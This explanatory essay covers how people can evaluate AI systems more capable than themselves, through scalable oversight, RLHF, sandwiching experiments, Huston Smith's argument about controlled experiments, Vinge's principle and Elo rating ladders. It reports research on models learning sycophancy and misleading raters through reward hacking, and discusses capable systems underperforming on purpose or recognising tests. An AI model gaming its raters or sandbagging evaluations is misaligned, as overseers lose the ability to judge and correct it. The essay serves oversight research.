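# Evaluating systems more capable than their evaluators, and what this means for human oversight of AI

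## The question and the terms it needs

Evaluating a system more capable than its evaluator is an old problem in the theory of knowledge and a newer one in the supervision of artificial intelligence. An evaluator is the person, group, or model that tests or judges a system. In most testing the evaluator is more capable than whoever is being tested, as when a teacher who can do algebra marks a student's algebra. The difficulty starts when evaluators have to judge work they couldn't have produced and may not be able to follow. The capability gap is the amount by which the system exceeds its evaluator at the task in question.

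### One chess move, four questions

Suppose someone asks a club chess player to grade a move by an engine that beats every human. The engine has pushed a pawn at the edge of the board. She can see that the move is legal and doesn't lose a piece next turn, but beyond that she is mostly guessing. If the move looks pointless to her, it may be pointless, or it may pay off twenty moves later in a line she would never find.

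She can still easily establish that the engine is the better player by playing it and losing. Leike (2023), in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, called chess easy to evaluate because you can see who won without understanding the strategy. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, made a similar point about Go. AlphaGo Zero probably plays moves that top human players couldn't reliably recognise as good, yet wins and losses are enough to train it.

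So an evaluator may be asking any of four things:

1. Is the system more capable than I am?
2. By how much?
3. Is this particular output correct?
4. How will the system behave when nobody can check it?

The chess player can find out in an afternoon whether the engine is more capable than she is. It is harder to tell by how much, because losing fifty games out of fifty is consistent with an engine that plays like a strong master and with one far better than the world champion. She can't tell whether the pawn move was correct. In chess she has very good reason to assume it was, because an engine with this record rarely errs. But since she is relying on the record, she would assume the same about the one move in a thousand that is a blunder.

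How the system will behave unchecked matters little for a chess engine, which only plays chess, but it matters more for a program with access to a company's code. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that the point of evaluating anything is to predict how it will do outside the test. He also asks whether Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be good at chess if it could defeat a world champion and then lose to an amateur. The hypothetical illustrates that "more capable" holds only for some range of tasks and opponents, and that results from one part of that range may be a poor guide to another.

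Ground truth is the correct answer, when someone can know it independently of the system and of anybody's opinion. Our player has it for a finished chess game but not for the pawn move. A judge is the weaker human or model that decides which answer or argument to accept. Much of the research on supervising AI roughly treats the judge's verdict as a stand-in for ground truth. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that current proposals assume a single human can give a clear and correct judgement on each small piece of a hard task, when human experts disagree on some of those pieces.

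A control-oriented method is a way of studying something by predicting its behaviour and manipulating it under set conditions. Examples include playing the engine fifty times from chosen positions and nearly every test of an AI model. The term is unrelated to "AI control", a research programme on the safe use of models that might be working against their users. The scholar of religion Huston Smith argued that such methods can reveal only what is inferior to the people using them.

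### How a rater's mistakes get into a model

Developers use evaluators' judgments to train language models as well as to assess them. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers then adjust it using human preferences, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. This process favors true answers only to the extent that raters do. If raters reliably prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model scores it highly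 and the language model learns to produce it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses one such error mathematically, the preference for answers that agree with the user. In the idealised version of the procedure, training multiplies the probability of each answer *y* by e^(β*r*(*y*)), where *r* is the learned reward and β is how strongly training favours answers with higher reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement with a user's false belief therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with this multiplier among the untrained model's answers.

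Suppose the untrained model endorses a user's false claim 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time. Suppose also that raters pick the endorsing answer in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1 in the standard model of such choices. With β at 1, the trained model endorses the claim 64% of the time. With β at 3, it does so 93% of the time, so a moderate bias in the raters can become an extreme one in the model. By the same formula, if the untrained model almost never endorses the claim, training has almost nothing to amplify. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

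Sycophancy of this sort is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the score that a judge or test gives without doing the intended task better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the classic example of an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it may shut its eyes. If it is rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses, because clean offices use more bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Both measures track cleanliness well enough until a system starts optimising them, a pattern that economists call Goodhart's law. The robot's designers would notice the dirty floor, but the chess player would have no such check, because she would see only moves that look good to her.

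Researchers disagree about how far ordinary training pushes models towards fooling their raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories, then gave human evaluators three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. With a reward model built from general human preferences, training barely improved the answers, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. This result is probably unsound. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories so short that, in some 86 to 88% of examples, the model in training couldn't have determined the answer. The reward model never received the story, so the model in training could learn little except how to sound plausible.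 When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and used a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

They re-ran only that one setting, without the human evaluators, and they don't doubt the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. That incentive seems real, but its strength in a properly built pipeline is unknown. The repair shows that honesty is better rewarded when the judge has access to the relevant facts. This offers no reassurance when the judge can read everything relevant and still not understand it.

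### Scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues also introduced the term scalable oversight in 2016, with a fairly modest meaning. They had in mind a person who could judge the system's work but didn't have time to check all of it in detail. The cleaning robot's real objective, for example, might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers rely on quick checks such as "is there any visible dirt on the floor?" Scalable oversight was the problem of getting good behaviour from a few slow judgements and many quick ones.

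*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Leike illustrated the worry with a graph in which, as AI progresses, the difficulty of the tasks it can do rises while the difficulty of the tasks humans can reliably evaluate stays constant. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross. The term's meaning has continued to change. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight*, a community wiki entry last edited in December 2025, describes an approach in which AIs supervise each other. The common core is a family of methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor.

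Events in 2026 have made the older meaning relevant again. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects the developers' own reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the human to understand what they approve. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote this year, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

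Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of work will overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to follow. This seems right as a description of 2026, and it means that a reviewer can lose track of a system even without a capability gap in the strict sense. More reviewers or more time would in principle help with volume, but they wouldn't help the chess player. Bodkin and colleagues add that nobody has documented a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so as far as the public record shows, these protocols are still research proposals.

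### Sandwiching

Testing whether a method helps people judge work beyond their competence requires someone who knows which judgements were right, so the work can't be beyond everyone's competence. Cotra suggested a way to start research despite this problem, which she called sandwiching. Researchers take a model that is more capable than one group of people at some task and less capable than another group, and look for ways to help the weaker group reach the judgements that the stronger group would have made. Her running example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that had absorbed a great deal of both medical knowledge and misinformation. The challenge was to find out whether people with no medical training could get it to give only the good advice.

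Bowman and colleagues turned this into an experimental design. The non-experts may question the model however they like, but they get no help from the experts, not even from books the experts have written. They work until they are convinced that the model performs reliably, and only then do the experts mark the result. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers revise the method and start again. They aim for a method that lets non-experts get the right result on the first try, consistently enough that experts no longer need to mark it.

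Their own trial was a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts. Hired participants answered multiple-choice questions with or without a chat assistant that was often wrong. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, which asks about short stories of some 5,000 words. For QuALITY, participants had five minutes, too little time to read the story.

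| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone, which is encouraging. They used only conversation, asking for quotations they could look up in the story, or resetting the chat and asking again to see whether the answer changed. Less encouragingly, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help, but when their pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. The trial was also easier than the real problem, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which of their methods worked. The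 researchers dropped one participant from each group of five for doing too well unaided. The design requires participants to be less capable than the model, but dropping them left only four people per task.

Leike noted that sandwiching works only where there are trusted experts. He preferred to get ground truth by planting a flaw in a real answer and testing whether evaluators find it with and without assistance. This method doesn't need an expert at the end, but the planted flaws must resemble those a model would make by itself, and he conceded that the flaws people plant tend to be easy to find.

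Sandwiching doesn't cover the case that motivates it, a system better than every human at a task, because no expert exists to check the result. Cotra raised this problem herself, asking how anyone could verify that such a model was doing its best to help. She tentatively answered that if techniques had let less capable people match more capable ones in several different fields, without using the more capable group's knowledge, they would have a good chance of continuing to work. This is reasonable, but it extrapolates from gaps between humans to gaps between humans and a more capable system, so no sandwiching experiment can test it. Cotra was also unsure how much researchers could learn from the approach about a model that behaves well during training because it is in training.

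## Huston Smith's argument that controlled experiments reveal only what is inferior to us

Sandwiching experiments are based on the assumption that people can learn about a system more capable than they are if they find a good procedure. Huston Smith (1919–2016), an American scholar of comparative religion, thought that controlled experiments could never be such a procedure, because they reveal only what is inferior to us. He made this argument in *Beyond the Post-Modern Mind* (1982, revised 1989), and a post on Patheos reproduces the central passage.

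Smith held that an epistemology (an account of what counts as knowledge and how people acquire it) aimed at control rules out in principle anything transcendent. He cited Francis Bacon's advice to "put nature on the rack", meaning to force answers out of it by experiment. Smith thought this works on nature because its elementary parts have neither mind nor freedom, so experimenters can control them. He argued that things superior to us would not fit into our experiments, any more than abstract thought would fit into experiments devised by woodchucks. Smith didn't say what the woodchucks would test, but if they tested digging speed, humans would score badly and the results would not show that humans can do algebra.

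### What Smith meant

Smith defined the transcendent as something better than we are by every measure of value we know, and by some that elude us. He named intelligence and compassion among the measures in an interview with Michael Toms, which Eb / ScottB (2004) reposted as *Huston Smith on the Sanctification of Science and the Dethroning of God*. The definition is demanding enough to exclude a chess engine, which beats every human by one measure but is inferior to a toddler by most others.

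In the same passage, "effective knowledge" means knowledge that gives people power over the thing they know. Smith compared trying to gain such knowledge of a superior being to trying to nail a drop of mercury with your thumb. In the chess example, a player who understood the engine well enough to steer it into a losing position would have effective knowledge of it. A player who knows only that the engine keeps winning has a different kind of knowledge, and much of what follows depends on whether that kind is worth having.

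Smith was writing about religion and science. By superior things he meant God and angels, and he complained that modern Westerners had lost faith in them because they took science as the final word on what exists. He might have denied that people could build a machine superior to themselves. The physicist and scholar of religion Ian Barbour (2001), in *Science and Scientism in Huston Smith's Why Religion Matters*, reports Smith's principle that we cannot get more from less. But the argument doesn't require the superior thing to be divine. If the argument is sound, it applies to anything that exceeds its examiner, and experiments can't answer even the easiest of the four questions, whether a system is more capable than its evaluator.

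### The argument in steps

Smith never numbered his premises. A fair reconstruction, using the earlier definition of a control-oriented method as one that works by prediction and manipulation, is:

1. A control-oriented method registers only what experimenters can make behave on demand.
2. Experimenters cannot make anything superior to them behave on demand.
3. Therefore a control-oriented method cannot register anything superior to the experimenters.

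The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. It is less clear how strong a conclusion Smith wanted. In *Spirituality in an Age of Science* (2000), he wrote that science cannot detect things greater than we are. In the Toms interview, he said that science can powerfully suggest a transcendent realm but can never prove it. The reconstruction uses the first, stronger claim because the second is also true of many ordinary things that experiments support without proving.

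Smith also gave three reasons for the second premise, in different places. The first is that superior beings would outmanoeuvre us, or "dance circles around us". The second is that we don't know what an angel's variables are, so we can't hold them fixed. The third is that an experiment has to reduce its variables to a single alternative and find out which side is true, and he thought nobody could do this with an object more complex than the experimenter. These reasons need separate answers, because a thing may be complicated without being evasive.

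If both premises hold, Smith is right that a failed search for angels is not evidence against them. The experiment would find nothing whether or not angels existed, so an empty result shouldn't change anyone's opinion. Smith thought that modern culture had made the mistake, on a grand scale, of treating such results as evidence against angels.

The same reasoning doesn't support the existence of angels either. Toms suggested that Smith's argument might explain why psychic experiences are so hard to produce in a laboratory, and Smith agreed and said he believed paranormal powers were real. But these experiences would be just as hard to produce if nobody had such powers. Applying the argument to psychic powers is also strange, because someone who can read minds needn't be superior in any other way and could presumably take a card-guessing test.

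### Detection without control

In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. They did so without manipulating either planet, which refutes Smith's first premise if the premise is about science as a whole. A defender of Smith can fairly reply that the premise is only about experiments in the strict sense, and that this was an observation. But that reply narrows the argument, because people might still discover something superior to us by other means.

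The theologian Gregory Peterson (2001) made a version of this point in *The Matter of Religion and Science*, published in *Zygon*. Smith's later book *Why Religion Matters* defines science as the facts that controlled experiments require us to believe, logical extrapolations from those facts, and whatever else scientific instruments let us see. Peterson objected that this definition hardly works even for physics, where hypotheses and long-running research programmes matter as much as single experiments. He could have added that the clause about instruments covers what telescopes show, much of which nobody controls.

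In *Huston Smith Replies to Barbour, Goodenough, and Peterson* (2001), Smith answered that he had deliberately drawn the definition as narrowly as possible. He argued that the hard sciences have knockdown proofs, and so have a right to tell the rest of us what to believe. Without experimental proof, a hypothesis is only probable and that right weakens. This defence concedes more than Smith seems to have noticed, because if evidence from outside the laboratory can make a hypothesis probable, it can do the same for the hypothesis that something superior to us exists. Smith himself used such evidence this way in the 2000 essay, where he pointed to the fine balance of forces that allows the universe to support life, and thought such coincidences might one day lead science to endorse a mind behind it all.

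Barbour's reply in *Zygon* gives another useful example, though he offered it to defend evolution. He wrote that nobody can control what happened in the distant past, but biologists can still test parts of the theory experimentally and compare living species. The human form of the protein cytochrome c is a chain of 104 amino acids. The rhesus monkey's version differs from it in one, the horse's in 12 and the fish's in 22, as expected if fish are more distant relatives of humans than horses are. Biologists have learned about the common ancestors even though they cannot experiment on them.

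Chess raises a different difficulty, because the club player's match against the engine is an experiment. She cannot make the engine do anything except take its turn, but she controls the setting, and this is enough for her losses to show that the engine is stronger. Similarly, a woodchuck colony that kept finding its burrows blocked, whatever it tried, could conclude that something was better than woodchucks at controlling burrows, but it would still know nothing about abilities such as algebra.

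So the first premise is false if "register" means "detect", but closer to the truth if it means "register in detail", because the player can't learn about the pawn move, or about qualities of the engine that don't affect who wins, just by losing.

### What Smith's critics left alone

Most of the published criticism of Smith concerns other matters, and a reader could accept it without rejecting this argument. Barbour spent most of his reply on intelligent design and on evolution, which Smith thought rested on "extraordinarily thin" evidence. In *A Setback to the Dialogue*, the biologist Ursula Goodenough (2001) also defended evolution, along with the idea that new properties emerge from simpler parts. For example, a cell can move when two proteins begin to slide past each other. Peterson's other complaints were that Smith blamed science alone for the decline of religion and exaggerated how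 much the world's religions agree. Pigliucci, in *The Place of Science*, ridiculed the parallels between physics and mysticism in an earlier book of Smith's.

The critics in *Zygon* were closer to agreeing with Smith on the second premise, that superior things escape control. Barbour asked, apparently rhetorically, how anyone could conduct a controlled experiment involving God. Peterson wrote that the physical sciences will never give us a picture of the transcendent. This concession may be reasonable for God, but it is much less reasonable for a computer program.

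### Controlling something more capable than oneself

Being better than someone at a task doesn't confer general power over them. A prison guard can keep a much cleverer prisoner locked up. Psychologists regularly run controlled experiments on people who are better than they are at the skill being studied. In the early 1970s, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Someone who isn't a master can run this experiment and understand from the results that the master's advantage lay in recognising patterns from play rather than in a better memory for everything.

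Software is even easier to control. An evaluator with a copy of a language model can duplicate it, start every copy in the same state, and ask a thousand of them the same question, changing one word for half. Psychologists can't do this with people, because they can't return a person to the state she was in before she heard the question. In this respect, evaluators have more control over a model that outperforms them than psychologists have over human subjects.

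This also answers Smith's point about complexity. The evaluator reduces the experiment to a single alternative by changing one word, even though nobody understands the network's billions of parameters. Experiments can also work when some of the variables are unknown. Medical researchers don't know everything that affects whether a patient recovers, so they assign patients to the drug or the placebo at random. This spreads the unknown factors about equally between the two groups, and the researchers attribute a large enough difference to the drug. Randomised trials could deal with an angel's unknown variables in the same way, if it agreed to take part in enough of them.

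The angel might not agree to an experiment, which leaves Smith's point about being outmanoeuvred. He defines a transcendent being as better than us by every measure, which presumably includes the ability to avoid experiments it doesn't want to take part in. That makes the second premise true almost by definition, but nobody has built such a being. For a system that is superior only in some respects, the premise depends on which respects. Writing better proofs than its evaluators doesn't make a model harder to copy and reset, but being better than them at finding holes in computer security or persuading people does make it harder to keep in an experiment. The second premise is therefore false of a chess engine and would come closer to being true as systems came to exceed people at more of the skills that control depends on.

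### Why manipulation is worth so much

Smith saw control as limiting what people can know. Two philosophers of science have argued that control is one of the best sources of knowledge, including about things nobody understands well.

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking asked why anyone should believe in electrons, which nobody has ever seen. He described an experiment at Stanford in which physicists were looking for free quarks, particles that would carry a fraction of the electron's charge. The physicists suspended a tiny ball of niobium and, a friend told him, adjusted its charge by spraying it with positrons to raise the charge or electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that if you can spray them, they are real. Someone who uses electrons to investigate something else relies on what electrons do, and the tool would fail if they didn't behave that way. The sprayer would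 still work even if physicists substantially revised their theory of the electron.

This is nearly the reverse of Smith's attitude, though Hacking shared one of Smith's suspicions. In a 1989 paper on gravitational lensing, Hacking doubted that astronomers were entitled to as much confidence in distant objects they could only observe as experimenters have in objects they can manipulate. Smith could have accepted that knowledge without manipulation is less secure, but his claim that experimenters can manipulate only their inferiors goes much further.

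James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) builds a theory of causation on the same idea. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X and is unrelated to Y's other causes. People needn't be able to carry out the intervention. For example, the moon causes the tides because the tides would change if something moved the moon. On this account, causal knowledge is knowledge of what would change under manipulation, but it isn't limited to things humans can manipulate.

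Evaluators can apply Woodward's definition to a language model. Suppose an evaluator with no medical training gives a model the same case notes two hundred times, and in half of the runs adds a remark that the patient's doctor suspects lupus. If the model diagnoses lupus in 70% of the runs with the remark and 20% of those without, the remark is affecting the diagnosis. That may be an important fact about a system that knows far more medicine than she does, but she still doesn't know whether the patient has lupus. She can't even be sure that the model was wrong to take the remark into account, since a doctor's suspicion is some evidence.

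The experiment also doesn't establish how far the finding extends. Woodward stressed that causal relationships hold over some range of changes and may break down outside it, as a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it only until the weight is too great. An evaluator who has varied the doctor's remark has learned how the model responds to doctors' remarks in case notes like these. The evaluator can only extrapolate to how it would respond to a remark from a hospital's billing department, or how it would behave when nobody is reviewing its diagnoses. Interventions are therefore very good for finding out what a system's behaviour depends on under test, but much less useful for predicting how it will behave when nobody can check it.

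### The elephant and the mirror

Experiments can also miss an ability in animals that are less intelligent than the experimenters by the experimenters' own measures. The standard test of whether an animal recognises itself is to put a mark on a part of its body that it can see only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and then touches the mark, it has probably understood whose reflection it is. Chimpanzees often pass. Two Asian elephants failed in a 1989 study, where the mirror was fairly small and stood outside their enclosure, beyond their reach.

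Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss tried again at the Bronx Zoo and reported the result in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (2006). They built a mirror about two and a half metres square, strong enough for elephants to push against, and put it in an enclosure with three females. The elephants inspected the mirror, tried to look behind it, and then began using it to inspect themselves. One pulled her ear towards the glass with her trunk. The researchers then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and a colourless sham mark on the other, in case the elephants could detect the paint by feel or smell. An elephant named Happy repeatedly touched the white cross with her trunk and ignored the sham mark.

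Only one of the three elephants passed, and the comparison with 1989 isn't clean, because the animals differed as well as the mirrors. The other two may not have recognised themselves, or may not have cared about a spot of paint, since elephants throw dirt over themselves for comfort. But Happy's success shows at least that the earlier failure, with a small mirror better suited to an animal the size of a chimpanzee, was weak evidence about elephants in general.

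This counts against Smith in one way, because the elephants' ability had gone unseen although nobody thought elephants were superior to psychologists. The apparatus seems to have suited the elephants poorly. That can happen whether the subject is more or less capable than the experimenter, and researchers can sometimes fix it. But Plotnik and his colleagues could fix it because they already knew what self-recognition looks like and had an idea of what might be stopping an elephant from showing it. The woodchucks don't know what algebra looks like or what might be stopping a human from showing it, so building bigger clover patches would not help them detect it.

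### What remains of the argument

Smith had used a better image for this decades before the woodchucks. Kenney (2015), in *Why Religion Matters and the Purposes of Higher Education*, quotes a 1955 passage in which Smith imagines a colony of flies living on Raphael's painting *The School of Athens*. The flies have crossed it many times and know the bumps in its surface, some of the colours and perhaps the smell of the pigments. They will never know why these colours form these patterns, or what Greek philosophy has to do with it. They have no concepts for most of what is there, even though they aren't trying to control the painting and nothing is being hidden from them.

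The objections to the other version don't defeat this one. It draws on the last part of Smith's definition of transcendence, the measures of value that elude us, and it doesn't need a premise about control. An evaluator can score a system only on qualities she can measure, and she may not know that others exist. A quality she can't measure may even show up in her results as a fault. A panel of club players grading moves by eye would mark down the engine's pawn push, and they would learn of their mistake only from the result of the game. When there is no final result that is clear to everyone, as with strategic advice whose consequences take thirty years to arrive, the evaluators' verdict might be the only score the system ever gets.

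A more modest form of Smith's remark about superior beings dancing circles around us also holds up. Unlike Neptune, some subjects can choose what an observer sees. The player could conclude from her losses that the engine was stronger because the engine was trying to win. A grandmaster who wanted to pass for a beginner could lose to her on purpose, and her record of the games would not measure his strength. Good performance under fair conditions shows that a subject has at least that much ability, but poor performance shows a lack of ability only if the subject was trying and, as the elephants suggest, the apparatus suited it.

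A system doesn't have to be more capable than its evaluator to underperform deliberately. A child who doesn't want to wash up can do it badly on purpose, but parents usually notice because they know what a child that age can do and have seen the trick before. An evaluator has a poorer idea of what a system more capable than she is could do at its best, so she is less likely to notice when it underperforms. She can copy and reset the system to test it under many more conditions than a parent could, which helps if it performs badly only in some of them. Some language models can recognise some tests, and repeated testing helps less if the system can recognise a test in every condition.

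## Predicting and scoring an agent stronger than oneself

A club player facing a strong chess engine can't predict its next move, but she can predict with some confidence that it will win. People who test AI systems often can't predict what a strong system will do either, so they give it tasks with clear results and count its successes. How much they learn depends on what they already know about the system's aims and whether they have tests hard enough to measure its ability.

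### Why a weaker player can't predict the moves

If the player could predict the engine's move in every position, she could play as well as the engine by making the move it would make in her place. She can't play that well, so she can't predict its move in every position. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, generalises this to any domain too complicated for perfect play: a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The editor John Campbell rejected his proposal for a story about a human with amplified intelligence, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

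The principle applies only in complicated domains. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. The principle also doesn't work in reverse, because an agent can be hard to predict without being smart. A program may search for solutions where people rarely look and still be less capable than people overall.

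A reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle objected that a person could in theory work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get its exact moves. But Deep Blue examined something like 200 million positions a second, so a person who examined one a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. A more practical way to get the moves is to run a second copy of the program under the same conditions. An evaluator who can do that knows in advance what the system will do, at least in situations she can set up. Vinge's principle is therefore about what people can predict unaided. A player could learn from a copy of the engine that it is about to push a pawn, but she still wouldn't know whether the push was good.

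### Confidence about the result

Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a smarter agent's moves while being confident of the result they lead to. Both can be true even though the moves produce the result.

Suppose the engine has 20 legal moves and the player, having no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. If a program that picks moves at random replaced the engine, her forecast of the next move would be the same, but she would expect to win, whereas she expects to lose to the engine because she believes it is strong. She should also react differently to surprises. When a move looks terrible to her, she has probably missed something if the engine played it, but it is probably a blunder if the random program did.

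Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, used this to explain what people mean when they call someone a better player. He would guess the same moves for the chess player Garry Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, but he expected the game to end in a win for Kasparov. His estimate of how much better Kasparov was amounted to the probability he put on that win.

### Yampolskiy's proof

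The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to turn Vinge's principle into a formal impossibility result. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
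2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So that person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can make such predictions.

Being able to predict a system's decisions implies being as smart as the system only if the person predicts without help. Someone who runs a copy of the system can predict its decisions and make the same ones, but this shows only that a person with a copy of a superintelligence can do what a superintelligence does.

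The step also requires the person to match every decision, since predicting a superintelligence only at tic-tac-toe wouldn't make anyone superintelligent. The proof therefore rules out predicting every decision perfectly, but it allows for being right 95% of the time. A decent chess player can already guess many of an engine's moves, such as routine recaptures. This is limited reassurance, because the engine's whole advantage may lie in the few moves the player gets wrong.

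Yampolskiy accepts some of this. He writes that unpredictability doesn't prevent statistical predictions that beat chance, and he compares intelligent systems to physical processes whose outcomes people can predict without following every atom. He also quotes people who think we could predict much about superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. For example, a chemist can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

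Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. His proof doesn't support this, because people can sometimes guarantee that an action will stay within limits without knowing which action it will be. If the software between a game engine and the board accepts only legal moves, the engine will never make an illegal one. Defining which actions to allow is much harder for a system that sends emails and runs code. It may be impossible, but showing that would require a separate argument. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Programmers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed to make the proof easy.

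### Predicting a result requires knowing the goal

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts that they will reach the airport. To predict this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. If the friend secretly wanted to take him somewhere else, the same skill would make them less likely to reach the airport.

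Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he was making too much of this. One pointed out that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom by a path nobody can calculate, though gravity isn't intelligent. Another wrote that anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on. The thermostat reply seems right, and it shows that Vingean uncertainty doesn't require much intelligence, only something that adjusts its actions to reach a result. Pinball is different because someone who knew the chance of each bounce could work out where the ball would finish. Knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he will win, because, as another reader replied, you have to know that he is trying to win.

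A thermostat's goal is set on its dial, and a chess engine's programmers built it to win, but a language model's goal is harder to identify. Its developers know what they rewarded in training, which may have been the approval of human raters. But a model that reliably earns approval and a model that reliably tells the truth give the same answers until the raters make a mistake. Evaluators who aren't sure which model they have can't predict the result from its ability. If they assume a goal, greater ability will make them more confident in their prediction whether or not the assumption is right.

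People can sometimes recognise ability without knowing the goal. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example of an alien machine full of superconducting cables. Engineers could guess that the cables moved electricity efficiently, and that the machine's builder was very capable, without knowing what the electricity was for. But they could do this only because they know about superconductors. In another of Arbital's examples, an 11th-century reader shown a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't recognise it as a good way to cool a house. The same reader would presumably notice the cool air if somebody switched one on. Scoring results is attractive because evaluators can often recognise a result they wanted even when they couldn't have recognised the plan for achieving it.

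### Measuring the gap by counting wins

If being a better player means being more likely to win, a series of games can turn the difference into a number. Chess organisations do this with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed. For a player rated *d* points below the opponent, the formula is:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equally rated players expect to score 0.5, a player rated 200 points lower expects about 0.24, and a player rated 400 points lower expects about 0.09. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten.

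Suppose our club player plays the engine 20 times and loses every game. If we ignore draws, her expected score is her chance *p* of winning a game, and her chance of losing all 20 is (1 − *p*)^20. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.139, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 317 points under the formula. With any smaller gap, 20 straight losses would have been less than 5% likely. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the engine is more than about 317 points stronger than she is.

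She can't put any upper limit on the gap. She would lose all 20 games about 94% of the time if the engine were 1,000 points stronger, and more than 99.9% of the time if it were 2,000 points stronger, so her result fits both gaps almost equally well. Further losses would raise only the lower limit, and slowly. Fifty straight losses would bring it to about 484 points, and a thousand to about 1,009.

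The club player needs a ladder of players between herself and the engine. Four such players make five steps. If the stronger side wins 75% of games at each step, its odds are 3 to 1, which is a gap of about 191 points. The five steps add up to about 954 points, or odds of 243 to 1. If each neighboring pair plays 100 games, the margin of error on the total is roughly 175 points either way. The ladder sets an upper limit on the gap because the engine sometimes loses to the player just below it, which would hardly ever happen if it were 2,000 points stronger than the club player.

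This assumes that odds multiply from one step to the next, which may not hold if one player's style troubles a particular opponent. The ladder also needs opponents near the top. For decades humans filled that role for chess programs, as the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* record. Programs were beating club players in the 1960s, lost a match to the International Master David Levy by 4.5 to 1.5 in 1978, and defeated a grandmaster in 1988. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. The formula converts that result to a lead of about 58 rating points, but six games are far too few to trust the number. Today's engines are so far ahead of every human that only other engines can serve as the top steps. Someone testing the strongest engine can still make opponents for it by giving copies of it less computing time.

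The method also requires a clear result, such as checkmate, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Some public leaderboards compute similar ratings for chatbots from people's votes between two answers, so voters' mistakes affect the ratings much as raters' mistakes affect RLHF. Some researchers also use Elo ratings to model oversight itself.

### METR's ladder of tasks

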